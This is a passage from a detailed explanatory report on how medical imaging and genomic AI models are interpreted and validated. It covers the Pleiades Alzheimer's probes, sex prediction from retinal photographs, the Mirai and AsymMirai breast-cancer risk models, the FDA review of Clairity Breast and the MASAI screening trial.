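Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its location in the genome less accurately. To find out which signals the diagnosis depended on, Goodfire then split the activations into sparse features, much as Lin and colleagues did with Leela. It estimated each feature's effect on the diagnosis from the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in the feature. Nine features accounted for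 most of the model's performance, and all were closely related to fragment length.

This was unexpected, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation and not to fragment length. To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 DNA regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90 per cent of the samples. They then used a weighted sum of these 11 to classify 25 people recruited for another study.

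| Measures used | AUC on the 25 people | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Using a separate test group is a strength of the design, because anyone choosing 11 measures from 2,478 is likely to pick some that work only by chance. But 25 people are too few to estimate the AUC precisely. If 12 of them had the disease, moving one of those 12 from the highest score to the lowest would reduce the AUC by a twelfth, or about 0.08. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap widely, so the claim that length generalises better is tentative.

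Fragment length, like the metal token, could reflect how the data was collected rather than the disease. If a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than other participants' blood before processing it, the lengths might differ for reasons unrelated to the brain. Goodfire acknowledges this possibility. The classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which the researchers see as a sign that it detects something specific to Alzheimer's. But it could also have failed there because it relied on a quirk of how one study collected its samples, which a different dataset would not share.

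No outside team took part in the work. Prima Mente built the model and is a customer of Goodfire, and the two companies say that validation in larger groups is under way. Independent replication is especially important because other researchers have had difficulty repeating findings about Alzheimer's disease and methylation in blood, as *MethConvTransformer* (2026) notes. The report calls the work an early proof of concept, which fits the evidence better than the claim on Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page that it is the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

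The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades is already being used in a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. GEN also repeats a success rate of 89 per cent for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, but doesn't say how many of the people tested were healthy or how often the model raised a false alarm.

Sparse features could help with X-ray models too. A feature that is active only over a metal token would be easy to recognise, and removing it would show how much a diagnosis depended on it. The race signal would be harder to recognise and remove, because it seems to be present almost everywhere in the image and could be split among many features, none of which a radiologist could name.

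### Pretraining data that the final developer never saw

A hospital that fine-tunes Pleiades cannot inspect the model's pretraining data, which the 2025 preprint describes only as an "extensive proprietary dataset". Whether this matters depends on what pretraining can pass on to the fine-tuned model.

Pretraining without labels can make it easy for a model to recognise which hospital a scan came from. It cannot teach the model that patients from a certain hospital are more likely to be ill, because it includes no diagnoses, but a few hundred labelled scans may then be enough for fine-tuning to do so. The pneumonia study gives some reason to expect this, because differences between hospitals accounted for more of the variation in its networks' features than pneumonia did.

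An overseer would therefore want to know which institutions and machines supplied the pretraining data, which groups of patients are missing from it, and how people or programs produced any labels. Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was so high partly because its labelling program counted X-rays where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A model pretrained on such labels would learn a looser definition of the disease than its next developer might assume.

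Another risk is that pretraining data may overlap with test data, because studies in this field often reuse the same public collections. Chen and colleagues pretrained on CheXpert, which Gichoya and colleagues used for external validation. A developer who didn't know that a model had been pretrained on CheXpert could fine-tune it, test it on CheXpert, and mistakenly report success on outside data.

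Developers can run some checks without the pretraining data. They can train a probe to predict the hospital from the model's activations, report the AUC separately for each hospital, compare errors between groups of patients, and alter a suspicious cue to see whether the diagnosis changes. All of these checks require someone to suspect the right cue. Searching the images for unknown problems is more thorough, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that flags suspicious X-rays for a person to review. If the collection is proprietary, only people with access to the images can run the software on it.

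## The model that reads a patient's sex from a retinal photograph

A network that predicts a patient's sex from an image has no clinical use, because doctors can find the patient's sex in the medical record. The record also provides the correct answer for nearly every image, which makes sex a good test of whether people can work out what signal a model has found. Specialists had not known that photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, contained information about a patient's sex.

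The optic disc is the pale spot in these photographs where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the main blood vessels pass through. The macula, to one side of the disc, provides detailed central vision, and the fovea is the small pit at its centre.

### A by-product of research on heart disease

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, mostly from Google, wanted to estimate people's risk of heart disease from the blood vessels in the retina. They trained networks on 1,779,020 photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the photographs came from EyePACS, a US service that screens people with diabetes for eye damage, and the rest from UK Biobank, a research study of volunteers aged 40 to 69. They averaged the results of ten networks, each with a standard design and 22 million parameters.

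The researchers tested the model on new patients, 12,026 from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. The last column shows the score from random guessing for sex and smoking, and from always answering with the average for the other traits.

| Trait | Test patients | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Each source | AUC 0.97 | AUC 0.50 |
| Current smoking | UK Biobank | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.50 |
| Age | UK Biobank | Off by 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
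| Systolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | Off by 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body-mass index | UK Biobank | Off by 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar | EyePACS | Off by 1.39 points | 1.67 points |

Both test sets came from the same sources as the training data, so this was not external validation. But unlike the pneumonia models, the network could not have reached its score by recognising the source of a photograph, because it scored 0.97 within each source separately. UK Biobank also took all its photographs with one camera model.

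The researchers made attention maps, a kind of saliency map, to find out which parts of the eye the model used. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each trait without knowing which trait each map was for. For sex, they agreed that the maps highlighted the optic disc in 78 per cent of cases, blood vessels in 71 per cent and nonspecific features in 50 per cent.

The maps came from separate, smaller networks, so they may not describe the one that scored 0.97. They also show only which parts of the image a network used. If a map highlights the optic disc, the network may have used the disc's size, shape or colour, or the vessels that cross it.

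### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) complained that nobody had replicated the result and that Poplin's team had neither shared the model nor explained it in detail. Ophthalmologists were guessing that the model used the layout of the vessels, the thickness of the optic nerve or even traces of mascara, a shortcut that would work in any clinic where women wear it.

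Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs and put it online. It identified sex correctly in 82.9 per cent of cases, which confirms that the signal exists. They had fewer photographs than Poplin's team and did not report an AUC, so their result does not test Poplin's AUC of 0.97.

They also used the network to test a genetic explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, which creates a patchwork of cells that might be visible in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome typically have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it did not need the patchwork. (The test cannot rule out mascara.)

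Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came closer to the original figure, with an AUC of 0.93. These clinicians wrote no code and instead gave 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designed and trained a network automatically. A second training run gave the same result.

External validation used 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent, and nearly all of the fall came from eyes with foveal disease. The model was right on 85.4 per cent of the 144 photographs without foveal disease but only 69.4 per cent of the 108 with it.

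Korot and colleagues plausibly infer that the fovea is important to the model, but the training photographs showed mostly healthy eyes, so the model might do worse on any retina that looks unfamiliar. Covering part of a photograph of a healthy eye is a more direct test. When Dieck and colleagues moved grey squares across 120 photographs, covering the area around the optic disc strongly changed their network's output in 80 per cent of them, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half.

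The signal is also present in poor-quality photographs, as the race signal is in poor-quality X-rays. Korot's model correctly predicted sex from 77.0 per cent of 714 photographs that the specialists had rejected as ungradable.

### The fundus sex index

Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues at Kagoshima University in Japan began with features that ophthalmologists could already name and measure. In 2020 they reported that these features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 in 111 photographs of young adults. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima.

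They took 42 measurements from each photograph. Four are the angles of the main arteries and veins, one is the angle of the line from the optic disc to the fovea, and one is how oval the disc is. The other 36 describe colour at nine places, with the average red, green and blue and the share of red in the total for each. A formula combines them into a "fundus sex index":

index = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + β₁x₁ + … + β₄₂x₄₂))

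The x values are the measurements, and the researchers fitted the weights β with a penalty on large weights. An index near 0 means the retina looks typically male, and an index near 1 means it looks typically female. Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in both groups.

Yamashita and colleagues say that these measurements determine sex with an accuracy of 80.4 per cent, but this figure is probably an AUC, which they used to measure accuracy. The averages support this reading. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, then

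AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Here d is 0.29 / 0.23 = 1.26, so the AUC would be about 0.81. The share of people classified correctly would be only about 74 per cent.

People can see which features the formula uses, which they can't do with a network. Women tended to have more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener colour around the disc. Dieck and colleagues also chose vessel angles, after their maps highlighted the area around the disc.

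What the index means beyond this is unclear. Across everyone on Kumejima, people with a more masculine index were taller, with a correlation of −0.40. But the correlation was 0.01 among men alone and −0.04 among women alone, so the overall link only reflected men being taller than women. The link with eyeball length persisted within each sex, but it was weak (−0.12 and −0.13).

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, found the same pattern for smoking as for height. Smokers had a more masculine index overall, but not among men or women separately. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had a more feminine index than other women. They suggest that female hormones may be involved, but call this hypothetical. Only 27 women had diabetes, and when the analysis included all these factors together, only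 sex remained significantly related to the index.

In both papers, the researchers compare their problem with that of chess, Go and shogi players, who can see which move a program recommends but not why it is better. A chess player can often find a move's purpose by playing out what follows. Researchers can't do this with a photograph, so they have to measure more features or alter the image and see whether the prediction changes.

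### From a network's pictures to tested hypotheses

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network to suggest features that they could then measure. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and they fine-tuned it on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. With so few images, it reached AUCs of only 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets.

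The researchers made saliency maps and also altered photographs to raise the network's score for one sex. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. From these impressions, the researchers formed 14 hypotheses, including one that men's vessels have more branches.

They tested all 14 on 100 photographs not used to develop the network, and nine showed a significant difference. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for multiple tests, and confirmed five. Men had greater total vessel length, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina and a darker area around the optic disc. The first three are closely related, so they are not really separate discoveries.

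The second test was essential because the first had greatly exaggerated the differences. The number of branches differed by 1.07 standard deviations in the first set of photographs but only 0.27 in the second. The difference in optic disc size fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and was no longer significant. *Insights into Systemic Disease through Retinal Imaging-Based Oculomics* recommends testing such hypotheses on a separate dataset, because searching many features can produce false discoveries. Delavari and colleagues criticise Yamashita's 2020 study for testing about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for the number of tests. This makes the individual sex differences it reported less certain but does not undermine its AUC, which came from cross-validation.

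Even the largest confirmed difference, 0.30 standard deviations for branching points, would give an AUC of only about 0.58 by itself. Someone judging sex from these features would have to combine several.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs looked at 100 pairs, each with one man's and one woman's retina, and tried to pick the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, watching a short presentation on the newly found differences and practising on 50 pairs with feedback. Afterwards, they judged 100 pairs without feedback.

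| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than chance. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. The AUC measures how often the man's photograph is picked from a random pair, so both groups' final scores were equivalent to an AUC of 0.66, near the lower of the network's two scores. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything the network learned, but people and a network can get similar scores from different cues.

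Like the grandmaster study, this one had no control group, so it cannot rule out that participants learned mainly from the feedback on 50 pairs rather than from the features in the presentation. The drop after practice suggests that the practice pairs were easier or that some of the learning faded quickly.

*From AI to Eye* (2024) describes a comparison using knee X-rays that could separate these explanations. Three readers learned from X-rays labelled with the patient's sex, and three others also saw maps of the areas that influenced a network's output. With only three people in each group, one unusually good reader could decide the outcome.

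Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz. They taught 210 people to use visible features such as the angle between two veins, then gave them 50 practice photographs and 50 test photographs. The participants averaged 54 per cent correct, and the best reached about 70 per cent. Judging single photographs is harder than choosing between two, but under the bell-curve assumption 54 per cent would correspond to only about 56 per cent on pairs. Differences in the teaching, the photographs or the volunteers' motivation may explain the rest of the gap.

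### The gap between named features and the full model

| Method | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 1,779,020 photographs | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 173,819 photographs | 0.93 |
| Yamashita and colleagues' 42 measurements | 1,653 photographs | 0.80 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 3,306 photographs | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| People trained by Delavari and colleagues | 50 practice pairs | 0.66 |

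The gap between 0.80 and 0.97 is larger than it looks. By the bell-curve formula, an AUC of 0.80 puts the average scores of men and women 1.2 standard deviations apart, while 0.97 puts them 2.7 apart. If the network used everything in the 42 measurements plus some independent information, that other information alone would need an AUC of about 0.95, since √(2.66² − 1.21²) is 2.37. On these assumptions, people have not yet identified most of the information the network uses to tell the sexes apart.

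However, the figures come from different populations and cameras, which may explain part of the gap. The index also adds up its measurements with fixed weights. If a vessel angle is informative only in eyes of a certain shape, a network could learn this but the index could not. Four angles are also a crude description of the vessels. The network may therefore be using familiar anatomy in more detail, rather than a feature ophthalmologists wouldn't recognize.

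An AUC of 0.80 does not show that the network uses the named features, either. As with the probes on AlphaZero, the information could be available without affecting the output. Researchers could test this by matching men's and women's photographs on all 42 measurements and running the network on the matched pairs. If its AUC stayed near 0.97, it would have to be using something other than those measurements. They could also change only the vessel angles in a photograph to see whether the network's output changes.

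### Signal and biological cause

A high AUC on new patients shows that something in the photographs is related to sex. Researchers must still find that feature and then explain why men and women differ in it. Delavari and colleagues confirmed that men in their sample had more vessel branches, but this does not show whether hormones, eye size or something else is responsible.

Researchers have some candidates for what the model detects. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women have thinner retinas around the macula, even after adjusting for eye length. This fits the maps that highlight the macula, but nobody has shown that a network detects the difference in an ordinary photograph. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) followed 109 schoolchildren from age 8.5 to 11.5.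 According to the group's 2026 paper, the accuracy of judging sex from the measured features rose from 56.3 to 73.1 per cent over that time. The rise suggests that sex hormones may contribute, but other things change at those ages too, and the study did not isolate the effect of hormones.

### Why sex matters in models for other traits

A model trained to predict something else may use sex without its developers' knowledge. On Kumejima, 582 of 838 men smoked, compared with 123 of 815 women, so men made up 82.6 per cent of smokers and 27.0 per cent of non-smokers. By the formula used earlier for hospitals, a model that recognised only sex would get an AUC of 0.5 + (0.826 − 0.270) / 2 = 0.78 for smoking. Its developers might conclude that it had found tobacco damage in the eye.

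Poplin and colleagues' model also predicted heart attacks and similar events, with an AUC of 0.70 from photographs alone. A prediction from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and body-mass index combined reached 0.72. Adding the photographs to SCORE, a standard risk calculator, left its AUC at 0.72. The model may therefore have largely been recovering facts that a doctor already knows, but the estimates are imprecise because only 105 test patients had an event. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) studied this possibility directly in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, using photographs of 3,000 people in Qatar.

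A model can have good reason to use a patient's sex, because some diseases may look different in men and women. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained networks to recognise sex in eyes damaged by diabetes. The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They suggest that the disease may affect the sexes differently, but warn that the maps cannot show which features the networks used.

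Deleting sex from a patient's record therefore does not hide it from a model that has the photograph. Overseers can calculate the AUC separately for men and women, as they can for each hospital. They should also compare error rates, because a model could rank patients well within each sex and still miss disease more often in one.

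## Predicting breast cancer from mammograms that look normal

Doctors can check a prediction of a patient's sex against the medical record, but nobody can check a forecast that a woman will develop breast cancer within five years until the cancer appears or the five years pass. Doctors who act on the forecast before then must rely on how similar forecasts turned out for other women.

Software for analyzing mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, includes detection models and risk models. A detection model looks for existing cancer and marks suspicious areas, which a radiologist can inspect and a biopsy can test. A risk model estimates how likely a woman is to develop cancer in the coming years. It can do this even when a radiologist sees nothing wrong with her mammogram, in which case there may be no suspicious area to mark.

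Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021), in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, compared radiologists with a risk model called Mirai at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. For cancers diagnosed within one year, the radiologists' assessments had an AUC of 0.92 and Mirai's had an AUC of 0.84. This comparison is biased towards the radiologists, because a suspicious reading leads to the biopsy that produces the diagnosis. For cancers diagnosed within five years, Mirai ranked the women's risk much better, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with the radiologists' 0.62.

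### How Mirai makes a forecast

Most risk scores in current use depend on questionnaires. The Tyrer-Cuzick model, a common standard, combines a woman's age, family history, hormonal factors and other details, which she may not know or her hospital may not collect. Mirai needs only the four standard images, which show each breast from above and at an angle. It processes them in four steps:

1. An image network converts each view into a list of numbers.
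2. A transformer combines the four lists into one for the whole mammogram.
3. Another part of the model estimates the Tyrer-Cuzick risk factors from this list. If the hospital supplies the real values, Mirai uses those instead.
4. The last part calculates the risk of cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. It adds an amount for each year that cannot be negative, so the five-year risk is never lower than the two-year risk.

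Yala and colleagues trained Mirai on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 women in Boston. The labels recorded whether and when a diagnosis of cancer followed.

The hospital used two models of scanner, both made by Hologic, and the scores from an early version of Mirai depended on which one was used. A classifier given only Mirai's output could identify which scanner had taken the image with an AUC of 0.76. The researchers then added a training penalty for output that revealed the scanner, and the classifier's AUC fell to 0.50. They did not test whether this works for scanners absent from the training data.

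Real questionnaire answers hardly improved Mirai's forecasts. Its C-index, a version of the AUC that covers all the time points together, was 0.76 with them and 0.75 without them. The researchers estimated that the mammogram had, on average, about 30 times as much influence on the result as the most important questionnaire item, whether a woman carries a harmful BRCA mutation. Few women carry one, so its average influence could be small even if it strongly affects the forecasts for those who do.

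### Results at other hospitals

The table gives AUCs for cancer within five years. The earlier image model was trained on the same Boston data as Mirai. The hospitals in Sweden and Taiwan had no questionnaire data, so the researchers could not calculate Tyrer-Cuzick scores there.

| Hospital | Examinations | Mirai | Earlier image model | Tyrer-Cuzick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General, Boston | 25,855 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
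| Karolinska, Sweden | 19,328 | 0.78 | 0.71 | – |
| Chang Gung Memorial, Taiwan | 13,356 | 0.79 | 0.70 | – |

Some of these cancers were probably visible already. Yala and colleagues left out every cancer diagnosed within six months of the mammogram, to focus on women whose mammograms seemed normal. They set a threshold at which Mirai wrongly labelled about 14 per cent of examinations in Boston as high risk. Mirai then identified 41.5 per cent of the future cancers, compared with 22.9 per cent for Tyrer-Cuzick at a similar rate of false alarms. By these figures, about one in eight of the examinations Mirai labelled high risk preceded a cancer. The proportion would be lower in ordinary screening because the sample excluded healthy women without five years of follow-up.

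Later the same year, *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger test of Mirai, at seven hospitals in five countries. The model's C-index ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, according to the summary from France's Institut national du cancer. At Emory, in Atlanta, Mirai identified 33.9 per cent of future cancers among Black patients and 40.0 per cent among White patients. The ASCO Post calls these figures similar, though a gap of six percentage points could matter in a large screening programme.

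Mirai's developers took part in both studies, and other researchers found a smaller advantage. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that Arasu and colleagues measured a five-year AUC of 0.67 for Mirai and 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick. Three models trained only to detect cancer scored between 0.63 and 0.65, nearly as well as Mirai, so risk models may partly be detecting early cancer rather than a tendency to develop it.

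None of these results explains what Mirai finds in an image. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* calls Mirai "largely a black box" and says it is unclear why the model seems to perform well.

### Comparing the left breast with the right

In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) tested one possible explanation. Radiologists already compare a woman's two breasts, because a difference between them can be a sign of disease. The researchers kept Mirai's front end, which converts images into numbers, and replaced the rest with a measure of how much matching areas of the left and right breasts differ. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) calls this measure "local bilateral dissimilarity". AsymMirai bases its risk score on it and can highlight the tissue responsible.

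They ran both models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients at Emory.

| Model | AUC within one year | AUC within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| AsymMirai | 0.79 | 0.66 |

AsymMirai kept about 85 per cent of Mirai's improvement over chance at one year and 76 per cent at five years. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the difference between the breasts was "a key to Mirai's reasoning". Their results show that asymmetry contains much of the information needed for the forecast, but they are weaker evidence that Mirai uses it. AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 5-year breast cancer risk from mammogram data* gives a correlation of about 0.7 between the two models' scores, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about half of the variation. Some correlation was inevitable because the models share a front end and both predict cancer better than chance.

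A more direct test would change the asymmetry in a mammogram and measure the effect on Mirai's risk score. For example, researchers could replace one breast with a mirror image of the other and check whether the score falls. The altered mammogram would be unusual, which might itself affect the score, so they would also need a comparison that changed the image just as much but preserved the difference between the breasts.

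AsymMirai is easier to follow than Mirai, but only in its final steps. In an invented example, the front end gives an area of the left breast the values (0.2, 0.9) and the matching area on the right (0.2, 0.1). A radiologist can see where the difference is and that it comes from the second value, but not what kind of tissue that value responds to. The comparison may also go wrong if the breasts are badly misaligned in the images.

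AsymMirai highlighted the same tissue repeatedly over time in 183 patients, and among them its AUC for predicting cancer within three years was 0.92. They are an unusual subgroup, only about 0.2 per cent of the patients. If the result holds in other data, it would give radiologists a specific place to examine, which most risk forecasts do not provide.

### What a 3 per cent risk means

A doctor who cannot check the reason for a model's forecast can still check whether its predicted risks are accurate. A model is calibrated if, among women given the same risk, the share who develop breast cancer matches that risk. If it gives 1,000 women a five-year risk of 3 per cent, about 30 of them should develop cancer within five years.

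The exact number will vary by chance. If each woman independently has a 3 per cent risk, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) = 5.4

so about 95 per cent of such groups would have between 19 and 41 cancers. A count of 25 would be no reason to doubt the model. With 10,000 women, the range narrows to between 267 and 333, and a count of 250 would suggest that the model overestimates risk.

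Calibration and AUC measure different things. If 3 per cent of women in a population develop cancer, a model that assigns every woman a 3 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and it cannot help a doctor decide whom to examine more often.

Good calibration overall can also hide errors in smaller groups. Suppose the 1,000 women attend two clinics, 500 at each, and 20 develop cancer at one and 10 at the other. The total is 30, but the real risks are 4 per cent and 2 per cent. Testers would find this only if they counted the cancers at each clinic separately.

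### The evidence for Clairity Breast

On 30 May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Clairity Breast, which calculates a five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening mammogram. The FDA's order (2025) uses the product's earlier name, Allix5. The agency's evidence summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5* (2025), describes a study of 77,511 past examinations of 44,112 patients at five sites in Georgia, Texas and California. None of the sites had supplied training data.

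The company had to show that Clairity Breast's AUC was above 0.64, a goal based on published results for questionnaire-based models. The AUC was 0.70, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.69 to 0.72. The company did not run a questionnaire model on the same women. That would have been a better comparison, because these models' scores vary with the population. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, for instance, reports an AUC of 0.57 for Tyrer-Cuzick.

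The AUC of 0.70 also includes cancers that radiologists had already found suspicious and that a biopsy confirmed within 90 days. These accounted for 439 of the 1,723 examinations that preceded a cancer within five years, or about a quarter. Without them, the AUC fell to 0.66. This figure is more relevant to women with normal-looking mammograms, and it is only slightly above the goal.

To check calibration, the company divided the examinations into ten equal groups by predicted risk. The table shows five of these groups and excludes cancers that radiologists had already found. The observed figures are estimates, because some women had no later examination.

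| Group | Predicted cancers per 1,000 | Observed cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Fifth | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Seventh | 28.9 | 27.4 |
| Ninth | 44.5 | 42.4 |
| Highest risk | 86.5 | 57.3 |

The seventh group closely matches the example of a 3 per cent risk. In the highest group, the model overestimated the risk by about half. When the company included the cancers that radiologists had found, the model was almost perfectly calibrated for that group, with 90.5 predicted and 91.9 observed. High scores therefore seem to partly reflect cancer that is already visible. Once a radiologist has ruled that out, a woman's risk is lower than her score suggests.

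FDA considered the overestimate acceptable because guidelines typically recommend extra screening or prevention above 1.7 or 3 per cent, so these women would qualify either way. It still required a warning that scores above 5 per cent should be interpreted with caution. The overestimate could matter to a woman deciding whether to take preventive medication, and FDA lists anxiety and unnecessary treatment among the possible harms.

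The subgroup results are less reassuring. With visible cancers included, the study did not demonstrate acceptable calibration for Asian women, women under 50, women over 65 or women with breast implants, according to FDA's summary. Without those cancers, only two of the 13 subgroups met the calibration standard: White women and women examined on the newer of the two compatible scanners. The AUC was 0.68 for White women and 0.63 for Black women. The standard required strong evidence that errors were within set limits, so a subgroup could fail because it had too few cancers. Failing therefore doesn't prove poor calibration, but it leaves a doctor with less reason to trust a score for a woman in that group.

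FDA limited the product to two Hologic scanner models and to images taken directly in two dimensions, not ones that a computer constructs from a three-dimensional scan. Radiologists must finish reading the mammogram before they consider the score, and doctors must not use the score to diagnose cancer or as the only basis for a decision. The label must also say that the product has not been shown to be effective for women with implants. In the study, only 21 examinations of women with implants preceded a cancer.

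The company also tested the score's stability by replacing one image in an examination with another valid image of the same view. The predicted risk changed by 0.43 percentage points on average. For a woman with a score near 3 per cent, a change of that size could determine whether she qualifies for extra screening.

The order does not require an explanation of which features in a mammogram raise the risk. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has since given a patient its first score in clinical use. The study of past mammograms supports the claim that women with higher scores are at higher risk, but it could not test whether women benefit when their doctors know the score.

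### A randomised trial of cancer detection

A trial can test that kind of benefit by comparing patients whose doctors use a model with similar patients whose doctors do not. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for detection, randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two forms of screening, according to HealthDay (2026). In the standard form, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to inspect, according to Lund University.

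In the trial's early results, the software-supported group needed 44 per cent less reading by radiologists, and screening found 29 per cent more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

The final results, published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), counted interval cancers, a measure closer to what patients care about. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

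| Result | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95 per cent interval from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with the software to 18 per cent more. The trial's claim is therefore that software-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse than standard reading by more than a margin set in advance.

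The increase in sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The published rates work out to about 338 cancers found at screening with the software and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Without the software, some of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Epocrates reports that the software group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of more aggressive types. If later screening rounds confirm this reduction, it would be better evidence of a benefit than the total number of cancers found.

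The MASAI trial could compare two forms of screening without explaining how the software worked. Random assignment made the two groups similar in age, breast density and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance must come from the form of screening. The trial tested the whole arrangement, including the radiologists and the rule for when a second one reads a mammogram. A hospital that bought the same software but always used a single radiologist could not assume it would get the same results.

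Doctors can also learn little about risk models from the MASAI trial, in which radiologists could inspect the areas the software marked and reject its mistakes. To test a risk model in the same way, researchers would have to offer extra scans to the high-scoring women in one group, give the other group ordinary screening, and count the advanced cancers in both over several years. Yala and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Mirai needed prospective trials before widespread use.

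Using a model to screen some women less often would require even stronger evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* describes the evidence on interval and fast-growing cancers as still developing. In the Clairity study, more than six in every 1,000 women with the lowest scores developed cancer within five years.

### When the scanner or the population changes

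Calibration depends on how common the disease is as well as on the image. If a model is used in a population where women with the same mammograms have half the risk, about 15 rather than 30 of every 1,000 women with a score of 3 per cent will develop cancer. The AUC might not change, because the model could still rank the women as well as before.

Something similar happened with the earlier image model from Boston. Yala and colleagues labelled women with a risk above 3.4 per cent as high risk. This threshold identified 32.9 per cent of future cancers in Boston but 0.6 per cent at Karolinska, although the model's AUC there was still 0.71. Lowering the threshold to 1.3 per cent raised the Karolinska figure to 18.9 per cent. Mirai's threshold worked better abroad, but it also identified a smaller share of future cancers than in Boston, falling from 39.7 per cent to 26.0 per cent at Karolinska,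 and it raised fewer false alarms there.

The scanner may affect the ranking too. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested Mirai on Mexican women and found a C-index of 0.63, well below the results from the seven hospitals. The C-index was 0.63 on Hologic scanners (interval 0.5 to 0.7) and 0.55 on scanners from another manufacturer, IMS (0.4 to 0.7). These intervals are too wide to show that the scanner caused the difference. Because the IMS interval includes 0.5, Mirai may have ranked the women on those scanners no better than chance.

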